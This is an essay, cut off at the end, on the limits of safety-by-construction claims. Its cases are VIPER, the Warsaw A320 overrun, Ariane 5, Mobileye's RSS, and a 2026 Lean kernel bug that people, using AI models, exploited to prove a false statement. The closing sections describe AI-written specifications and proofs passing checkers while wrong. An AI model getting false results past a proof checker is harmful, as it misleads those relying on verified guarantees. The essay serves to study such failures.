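# Safety-by-construction claims and the evidence they still need

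## What a claim of safety by construction says

A safety-by-construction claim is the claim that a system's design makes it safe, so outside testing is unnecessary or secondary. Programmers make this claim about software with a machine-checked proof, cryptographers about ciphers with a security proof, nuclear engineers about reactors that cool themselves without pumps, and some AI researchers about systems trained to have no goals of their own. Some of these designs have turned out far more reliable than their rivals, but others have failed in ways that the arguments for their safety didn't cover. Finding those gaps starts with identifying exactly what is claimed.

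The form is easiest to see in a mathematical proof. Let P be the property the designers want, A their assumptions and M a model of the system. The proof establishes one conditional:

> If the assumptions A hold and the model M describes the system, then property P holds.

Logicians write this as (A ∧ M) → P. The specification is P, stated exactly: what the system must or must not do. An assumption is a condition about the world, the hardware or the users that the proof takes as given. The proof establishes only that P follows from A and M. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, pointed out that a formal correctness statement includes its assumptions explicitly, as the antecedents of an implication, but that people easily overlook them in informal summaries and advertising.

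To get from there to "this machine, installed here, is safe", somebody has to show several more things:

1. The proof contains no invalid step.
2. M describes the system that the builders actually built, down to the instructions running on the chip.
3. A is true where the system operates, and stays true.
4. P is enough: a system with property P does not hurt anyone in the ways people care about.
5. Nobody interferes with the system in a way the designers left out.

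Harrison's (2008) conference slides show a chain from the actual requirements to a formal specification, then to a design model, and then to the actual system. Formal proof connects only the specification and the design model. The requirements and the system are not mathematical objects, and as Cohn pointed out, logic doesn't apply to an intention in an architect's head or to a piece of silicon.

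### A boiler that cuts out at 80 °C

As an invented example, suppose a hot-water boiler has an electric heater, a temperature sensor and a small controller that reads the sensor once a second. The maker has proved that the controller cuts the heater above 80 °C. Let T(t) be the water temperature at second t. The specification is that, for every t, if T(t) > 80 then the heater is off at t + 1. M is the controller's source code. A includes the assumptions that the sensor reads the true temperature and that the heater's relay opens on command. To prove the stronger theorem that the water never passes 82 °C, the maker would also need a world model, which is a formal description of how the environment responds to a system's actions. Here, it would describe how fast the water warms.

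The boiler can still burst. Suppose an installer has blocked the expansion pipe. Water expands as it warms, a full closed tank has no room for it, and the steel splits at 65 °C. The controller met its specification, but the specification was wrong because it only limited the temperature, and the owner wanted a boiler that doesn't burst.

If instead the sensor sticks at 60 °C, the program correctly compares 60 with 80 every second and leaves the heater on until the tank fails. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a boiler where assumption A is false.

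A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a formal proof, and its trusted core is called the kernel. If a bug in the kernel makes the checker accept an invalid step, the controller's source code may contain the mistake that the proof was supposed to exclude. For example, the code might test for exactly 81 °C instead of anything above 80 °C, and so miss a jump from 80 to 82. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can introduce an error later. If it reverses the comparison, the chip runs the wrong test even though the source code and the proof are correct.

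Finally, a tenant who likes very hot baths tapes the sensor to a cold-water pipe. The threat model, the list of what the designers assume an attacker knows and can do, should include him but probably doesn't. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an attacker would, is a good way to find cases like this.

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification and assumptions fit the real world and what people need. The blocked pipe and the stuck sensor are failures of validation, so more proofs about the code would not catch them. The checker and the compiler belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold but has not itself been proved correct. The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the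 parts it leaves out. In the boiler example, the proof covers only the source code.

Provided the checker is sound, the proof still rules out a class of mistakes in the controller's logic for every possible sequence of temperatures, including the ones no tester would think of. Both the proof and a pressure test of the tank belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

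### Proved, physical and structural claims

The boiler's maker offered a proved claim, the usual kind in software and cryptography. A security proof for a cipher is also conditional. It shows that the cipher is secure if certain assumptions hold, and these typically include that some mathematical problem is too hard for any attacker to solve.

A physical claim rests on the laws of nature. The standard example is a reactor that cools itself when the pumps stop. Engineers call a system inherently safe when its safety comes from physical properties or the absence of a hazard, not from added protective equipment. A boiler could also be inherently safe if its heater were so weak that, at 75 °C, the tank lost heat as fast as it gained it. A faulty compiler couldn't make the tank exceed that temperature, but wrapping it in thick insulation could, so the claim still depends on assumptions.

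A structural claim depends on the absence of something that harm would require. A remote hacker cannot connect to a boiler that has no network connection, and an AI that lacks a certain goal, or the power to act, supposedly cannot do the harm that goes with it. Absence is easy to check in a wiring diagram but much harder to check in a trained neural network, where no line of code marks where a goal would be. Even the safety property P is difficult to write down. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants at a 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop found no single concise definition of safety. Their candidates ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen", and only the speed limit seems precise enough for a theorem.

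### Why testing alone does not settle it

Even with so many gaps in the proof, testing the finished product is not an adequate substitute. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take some 585 years. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes or wrong results, is faster than testing by hand but still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

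Sampling works tolerably well for many physical products because their behaviour changes smoothly as conditions change. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of an experienced motorist who can take a car round the block and guess how it will climb a hill. He writes that a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A long run without failures often justifies less confidence than people hope, and how much it justifies is a statistical question.

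Abramson and Pike print Dijkstra's remark beside a contrasting one from Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in a piece of his code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

### The dispute over program proofs

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces proofs about programs to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct. Turing's proof dates from the late 1940s, and the best-known attack on the idea came three decades later.

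*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it, not because a chain of formal steps exists. Published proofs often fail, and other mathematicians catch the errors. Percy Heawood, for example, found the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture after it had stood for eleven years. Nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so on this view it could not earn anyone's trust.

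De Millo and colleagues had other arguments, which have aged better. A program is written from informal requirements, so the step from the requirements to the formal program must be informal too. Real specifications are also huge and odd; the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Finally, they argued that belief in a proof tempts designers to remove safety margins, which makes failures massive when they happen. They called this the Titanic effect. Their one example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

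Practitioners welcomed the paper. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a business computing manager, thanked the journal for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, in a note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), granted that the paper made excellent observations. But he objected that it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a view that only the most naive proponents of verification held, though he added that there were quite a few of them.

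De Millo and colleagues' central argument has not held up. They predicted that no verifier would ever display "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler both have machine-checked proofs. *Coinductive Program Verification* explains that a person can be justified in believing a verified claim without reading the code or the proof, provided the checker and its underlying logic are sound and the hardware worked correctly during the check. A small checker that many people have examined takes the place of mathematicians discussing each proof, but it does not check whether the specification captures the informal requirement.

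The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that deduction applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but cannot guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a machine, because a running program is a causal system. He concluded that a complete and general guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other researchers (1989) replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a parody, since verification papers stated their limits carefully. Fetzer answered in the same issue that Tony Hoare and Dijkstra had promised certainty. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

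On that reading, Fetzer was right, but he established less than the uproar suggests. A theorem about M is not a fact about a machine, but every calculation in physics has the same limitation, and engineers still use those calculations to build bridges. Paulson concludes that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, gives a counterexample to the stronger reading, that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one line of logic proves that any running program meets it. The example also shows that calling a program "verified" tells readers little until they have seen the specification.

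### VIPER

The scope of such a claim had practical importance for buyers of VIPER, a British microprocessor. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence research station, designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. The chip was deliberately simple. It had no interrupts and halted whenever it detected an error. In promotional material from 1987, which Cohn quotes, its promoters claimed that VIPER was the first chip on open sale with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

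RSRE had described VIPER at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the registers and memory, the "major-state" level splits an instruction into phases, the block level adds units such as the arithmetic-logic unit, and the lowest level describes the gates. A proof of the design would have to connect the top level to the bottom one. NASA commissioned a review, and Brock and Hunt (1991) examined each link between levels in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

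| Levels to join | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | RSRE, by hand | Invalid; Cohn later found errors in the major-state description |
| Top and major state | Cohn, with the HOL theorem prover; six months, over a million inference steps | Complete, but does not cover arithmetic |
| Top and block | Cohn, with HOL | She derived the effect of every instruction; the comparison with the top level remained unfinished |
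| Block and gates | RSRE, by simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

The one finished proof was weaker than it sounds because it never had to evaluate the arithmetic-logic unit, which was represented by the same expression at both levels. The unfinished proof did depend on the arithmetic, and Cohn reported that some additions, subtractions and comparisons in it looked neither obviously correct nor obviously incorrect.

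RSRE checked the gate-level design by differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to two versions of a system and looks for different outputs. It simulated the block description and the gate design side by side and used "don't care" values to reduce the number of cases. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so one test pattern covers two cases. A test that covers every case amounts to a proof. But the full 32-bit arithmetic unit was too big for this method, so RSRE checked it as eight 4-bit slices and gave an informal argument for the whole unit. In August 1989, RSRE used a better tool to repeat the low-level check on a newer version of the chip and confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs.

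The specification also had gaps. It omitted external resets and memory time-outs, which were among the chip's safety features, and never stated that the addition instruction adds signed integers. Cohn also found that she had swapped two line names when turning RSRE's block diagram into logic. She had already derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version and caught the mistake only by an unsystematic inspection. None of the errors in RSRE's own formal descriptions appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This weakened the claim, because the proofs were about something other than what the factory made.

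Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified, though its designers had specified it more thoroughly than traditional engineering would. The verification advertised for VIPER was achievable. Hunt's own FM8502 processor had proofs in a single logic from its gate-level description up to its instruction set, covering resets and memory delays, and it also had a verified compiler.

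RSRE's account of the proof changed over time. Kershaw (1989), VIPER's project leader, wrote of "a complete chain of proof" between the gate-level designs and the specification. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report two years later, he accepted that the proof was incomplete and, citing Fetzer, that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device. By then, according to a news story that Windley (1990) circulated, an Australian firm building railway-crossing controls around VIPER had threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Charter Technologies, which sold the technology under licence, took legal action against the ministry. The ministry denied Charter's allegations, and Charter ceased trading in May 1991. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

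In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). The ministry later said that it still thought VIPER the best design available and that no errors had been found in it, but that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991). The lack of known errors is evidence from inspection and trial, which the advertised proof was supposed to make secondary. Kershaw wanted more than one safeguard. He warned that a faulty software tool could report a design as "correct by construction", so he recommended a separate proof with different tools. RSRE was already paying for a second, independent gate-level design in another technology.

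## Specifications and assumptions that did not match the world

Even if the proof of VIPER had been complete, from the logic gates up to the instruction set, a railway-crossing controller built around the chip could still have lowered the barriers too late, because the proof did not cover trains. Large systems often fail this way, even though every part meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these system failures and point out that the requirements the parts satisfied may themselves be faulty. Their examples include Chernobyl and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A landing at Warsaw three years before the Ariane flight is a simpler case, because its outcome depended on a few lines of logic.

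### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, found that the aircraft had been serviceable. Its braking devices started late because the conditions in their control logic were met late.

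An A320 slows down on a runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in the air can crash an aircraft, so the software must establish that the aircraft has landed before deploying them. It can only infer this from sensors in the landing gear.

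| Device | Condition for it to work | At Warsaw, counted from first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main legs | Fully up after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | Full reverse thrust after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main legs above 80% of a computed reference speed | Working after about 13 seconds |

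Every condition in the table depends on both landing gear legs. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg, so a single leg in the air or resting lightly on the ground was enough to keep the spoilers and reversers from deploying. The crew could not override the lock.

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported wind from the right, so the pilot banked slightly to the right to counter it. By then a weather front was crossing the airfield and the wind had shifted behind them. The flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The aircraft touched down at an airspeed of about 151 knots, compared with a normal 130 for its weight, and a ground speed of 170 knots.

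At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, hard enough to compress its shock absorber. The left touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later, when the aircraft had slowed enough for its weight to come down on both sides. During those nine seconds, the crew believed they had landed and pressed the brakes, but the brakes had no effect.

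The wet runway had most of its effect afterwards. The commission thought the tyres were probably riding on a film of water from early in the roll, and the wheel brakes started working only four seconds after the left leg was down. Over the last 180 metres deceleration dropped by about 30%. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and would have needed roughly 310 metres more to stop.

A rough calculation suggests how much the nine seconds mattered. At the average deceleration it achieved during its roll, 2.1 m/s², the aircraft would have stopped from 170 knots in about 1,820 metres. Measured from first contact, that is about 200 metres before the end of the runway. The estimate is optimistic because it ignores the time the devices take to deploy and the lift on a fast-moving aircraft, so it would have been close even without the lock.

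The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew could still have aborted the landing, and they had not reacted to a tailwind that their own displays showed. The commission added that the aircraft's design had limited what the crew could do, and that the manual had corrections for much smaller effects but no method for calculating the longer landing distance at the higher speed.

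Somebody could have proved that the reversers never deploy unless both shock absorbers are compressed, and the theorem would have held throughout this landing. It rules out deployment in the air, but it does not ensure that an aircraft on the runway can brake. That would take a second requirement, that the reversers deploy whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and the sensors could not satisfy both requirements in every landing. The logic prioritised the first. Adding speed for windshear and banking into a crosswind are both ordinary airmanship, but together they produced a landing in which the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds before there was weight on both legs. The commission asked Airbus to examine an emergency override, which would have to be weighed against the risk of a crew using it in the air.

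### Ariane 5 flight 501

The A320's logic was designed for that aircraft, but the first Ariane 5, launched on 4 June 1996, reused guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the Ariane 5's main engine, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced the loss to one instruction in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement.

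The instruction converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The number was the "horizontal bias", BH, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. On this flight BH grew too large and the conversion raised an error. The processor then shut down, as the specification required after any error. The back-up unit had the same hardware and software, and it had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up when its angle to the airflow exceeded 20 degrees.

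The engineers had seen that such conversions were dangerous. They had analysed every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk. Because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%, they protected only four of them. BH was among the three left over, on the reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For BH the argument comes to this:

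> If the rocket flies an Ariane 4 trajectory, BH stays within the 16-bit range for as long as the alignment routine runs.

On Ariane 4, BH cannot get near the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, so the assumption that it would stay within the limit was correct. Ariane 5 accelerates harder and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, which made the assumption false.

The routine that computed BH served no purpose at that point, because it aligns the unit while the rocket is on the pad and its results mean nothing after lift-off. Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

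A formal proof would have helped up to a point. Proving that the conversion never overflows requires an upper bound on BH, so an engineer would have had to write that bound down as an assumption. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the project's actual reasoning was buried in so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Even with a proof, somebody would have had to compare the bound with the planned flight path, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables.

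Testing could have exposed the fault without any proof. The supplier could have mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight. Nobody did so, because testers work from the specification, which omitted the trajectory. The long series of simulated flights of the whole control system could also have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real inertial units in these simulations, but decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the original software against the recorded trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

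The shutdown rule was also based on the assumption that failures would be random hardware faults. Stopping a faulty processor and switching to a spare makes sense for those faults because two units rarely break at once, but a design error is present in both copies. The supplier had followed its instructions exactly. The Board traced the rule to a habit of treating software as correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended treating it as faulty until shown to be correct.

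### A driving rule with a proof

Ariane's range argument was informal and hard to find. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a safety argument for self-driving cars with its assumptions stated as numbers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to showing safety by mileage, which they thought would take some thirty billion miles.

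Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that a car never causes an accident, which is narrower than guaranteeing no accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it, so no rule for that car alone can prevent every crash. RSS defines causing an accident through five familiar driving rules: the car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it cannot see and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

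For the first rule, the model has a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in one lane:

> d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term, which is subtracted, is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

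The proof shows that the gap between the two cars is smallest either at the start or at the end, when both have stopped. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car brakes harder and so stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both stop. A rear car that starts with a gap of d metres still has room at the end. Induction extends this to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls to d, the rear car makes the prescribed response, and no collision can happen before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The next stretch of driving then starts from a safe state.

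For two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25, or about 83 metres. The two-second rule would give 60 metres. On a slippery road, the rear car may be able to brake at only 3 m/s², which raises the third term to 165.38 and the gap to about 125 metres.

If the software still assumes braking of 4 m/s² on that slippery road, it keeps a gap of 83 metres. When the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car responds on time and brakes as hard as the road allows, but it hits the stationary car at nearly 16 m/s (57 km/h). This happens even though the software followed the rule exactly and the theorem is still true.

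That calculation leaves the front car's grip unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes how this can happen on a slippery road. In snow, the front car brakes on a strip cleared by earlier tyres, while the follower, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. Koopman specialises in autonomous vehicle safety. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the study, so the criticism came from inside the project.

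Their main complaint was that nobody in the rear car knows how hard either car can brake. The front car's braking depends on its tyres, any replacement brakes and the driver's leg strength. The rear car's braking changes with wear, heat and puddles, and a slope or a bend reduces it further. A boulder falling on the road can also stop the front car faster than any brake. Assuming the worst value for everything would restore the guarantee but require a longer following distance, which Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars at 25 m/s. Braking is given in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity, and distances are in metres.

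| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car manages 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car manages 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car manages 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A car that always kept 727 metres would be safe from this kind of crash and useless on a summer motorway.

Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values as before. The formula then gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But during the half-second response time the front car slows while the rear car speeds up, and the cars keep closing for almost another second. They need a gap of about 2.4 metres. The original proof assumed, in the middle of a sentence, that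 the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the statement of the result did not repeat this condition. The error is small in this example and the corrected formula fixes it, but it appeared in a published safety proof, two pages into the argument. Koopman and colleagues found it while modelling the manoeuvre in software and examining the results.

To handle the unknown numbers, they proposed dividing the car's working conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry and straight" or "hill with possible ice". These are micro-domains of the car's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is built for. Each has firm bounds on braking, so the formula gives a provably safe gap inside it. The car may still pick the wrong region, and that uncertainty is explicitly statistical. They saw the alternative as choosing "worst" values that hold only most of the time, which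 hides this uncertainty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye had anticipated part of this in 2017. They wrote that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, that the parameter values could differ on wet or icy roads, and that regulators should set them. They also noted that if b_max were infinite, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it had already stopped. With the numbers used above, that would require a gap of 139 metres even on a dry road.

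Other early critics had doubted the idea of proof itself. Missy Cummings, who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told EE Times that what computer scientists consider provably safe is not what a test engineer would accept as safe. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive answered the first objections by inviting critics to find an accident where RSS blames the wrong party (Shashua, 2017). His team had checked a US government classification of six million crashes, in which 37 scenarios covered 99.4% of the cases, and had found none. This validates the part of the specification that assigns blame but not the braking values, because a rule can blame the right driver for a crash even if its safe distance was too short.

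Weast (2020) later defended the choice of values in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Weast argued that a car that had to guarantee never to hit the one in front would have to assume that every car has a racing car's brakes. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about one another, and an automated car must do the same. When another driver breaks those assumptions, the fifth rule still requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash.

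He is right that some limit is unavoidable. But once the limit is "reasonable and foreseeable", the guarantee holds only when real brakes and roads stay within it, and how often they do has to be measured. Weast also multiplies the failure rates of a camera system and a radar-and-lidar system to get a very small number, which is valid only if the two fail independently. They are much less alike than Ariane's twin units, but heavy snow can impair both.

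Mobileye has since moved somewhat closer to the statisticians' position. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call for both failures at least as rare as those of human drivers and no unreasonable risk, with the company open about what it counts as unreasonable. RSS remains a useful rule with a modest theorem. Its best feature may be that outsiders can ask where the value of b_min came from, which nobody outside the Ariane project could easily do with BH.

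### When an AI writes the specification

People who had thought about driving for a long time wrote Mobileye's rule. Language models can now draft formal specifications from an English description, along with the program and the proof. The proof checker will catch a bad proof, but it doesn't check whether the specification is right, so an error in the specification goes undetected.

The boiler from the previous section shows three ways a specification can be wrong. Its owner wants the heater off above 80 °C. A draft that requires this only above 95 °C is too weak, because a controller that keeps heating at 90 °C satisfies it. A draft that applies "when the temperature is above 80 and below 70" is empty, because the condition never occurs and so every controller satisfies it, including one that never switches the heater off. A draft that sets the limit at 80 °F is precise and provable but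 unfaithful to what the owner wants, because it would switch the heater off at about 27 °C.

Researchers can measure a specification's errors by checking it against a correct program and many damaged copies, made for instance by changing "greater than" to "equal to" or deleting a line. A good specification accepts the correct program and rejects the damaged copies. A specification that rejects 14 of 20 copies misses 30% of the errors tested. An empty specification misses all of them, and one that rejects the correct program either misstates the intended behavior or is too strict. Some damaged copies still behave correctly, so researchers have to remove those before the percentage means much.

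The count is reliable only if the reference program does what the user wanted. If one model misreads a sentence and writes both the specification and the program from that misreading, the two will match and the proof will succeed. A successful proof is therefore weaker evidence when a single model has produced everything, so a person who knows the system's purpose has to read at least the specification. This is much less work than reading the code if the specification is short.

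### Checking a specification against its purpose

Damaged programs test whether a specification excludes the errors somebody thought of. Another check is to try to prove statements that should follow from the specification and see whether any of them fails. For a following-distance rule, one such statement is that two cars travelling at the same speed always need some gap between them if the rear driver takes any time to react. Anyone who had tried to prove this from the original RSS formula would have failed and discovered the case where the rear car has better brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) carries out a check of this kind by machine. It expresses the same-lane part of RSS in the logic of a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, and proves both that the cars never collide and that the rule is optimal. The proof of optimality matters because a rule that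 kept every car parked would also prevent collisions, and a proof of safety alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

Engineers can also test a specification by running it. *Slow Down, Move Over* compiled its model into Python in a way that carries the proof over to the code, then used that code to drive simulated cars. Monitors derived from the model reported where the simulation departed from it, and any counterexamples were used to revise the model. Recorded data from the real world is better still, where it exists. Ariane's engineers had a predicted trajectory before the launch, and running the inertial software against it once would have exposed the problem. For the A320, engineers could have selected the fast and crosswind landings from a large set of recordings and measured how long after first contact the logic took to detect that the aircraft was on the ground.

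Users and outsiders notice things that recorded data does not contain. A pilot asked about the A320's landing conditions might have said that one landing gear leg touches down first in a crosswind and that pilots come in fast in windshear. Such reviews work only if the reviewers can see the assumptions and are allowed to dispute them. Before Ariane flight 501, contractors at several levels had all agreed to leave the variable BH unprotected. The Inquiry Board later recommended that the project list every implicit assumption its flight software made about the values supplied by equipment, and give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code itself. It also recommended that reviews include people from outside the project, who would examine the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that somebody had done a check.

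Some assumptions are about quantities and can be checked by measuring them. Koopman and colleagues suggest pairing each micro-domain with a physical test of its worst case, and having the car try its brakes from time to time to see whether they still perform as assumed. The measurements need to be more precise on slippery roads. From 30 m/s, a car on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stops in about 57 metres, and if the true value is 0.7 it needs 66. On ice, if the software assumes 0.2 and the true value is 0.1, the car needs 459 metres instead of 229.

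## The proof and the program that checks it

Even with the right specification, the guarantee depends on the proof, and formal proofs are usually too long for people to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, that takes a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs. Cohn used the proof assistant HOL on VIPER, and much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 is in another, Lean.

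The safety-by-construction claim for Lean is that it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had two AI systems write correctness proofs for cryptographic code. They write that Lean's kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from its axioms. In the summer of 2026, several people used AI models to get false statements past Lean's kernel.

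### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "list of numbers" in a programming language, and a proof as an expression of that type. A proof that A implies B, for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If somebody applies it to a proof of C, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the expression.

These expressions get enormous, so users write short commands called tactics, which Lean's user-facing layer expands. This layer is large, and anyone can extend it with metaprograms, which are programs that run inside Lean and build proofs. Nobody has to trust any of it, because the much smaller kernel checks everything it produces. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, gives a small example. An automated tactic could treat two forms of the same bit pattern as different values, and in one case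 this led to a bad proof, which the kernel rejected.

Theorems also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A command lists the axioms a theorem uses. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three: the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule about grouping equivalent objects. An unfinished proof appears in the list as an extra axiom. Rute (2025) advised on Lean's discussion forum that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

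Lean can export a proof as a plain expression, so other programs can recheck it. The main independent checker is Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust. Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. According to slides from Lean (2026), a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. For proofs from strangers, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It confirms that a submission proves the intended statement from permitted axioms, and it runs the kernel in isolation from the submitter's code.

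### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz process starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked as unfinished, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported the kernel bug as issue 14576. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone could use the bug to prove anything. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove that 0 = 1. The list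 of axioms for his proof was empty, so checking the axioms would not have revealed the problem.

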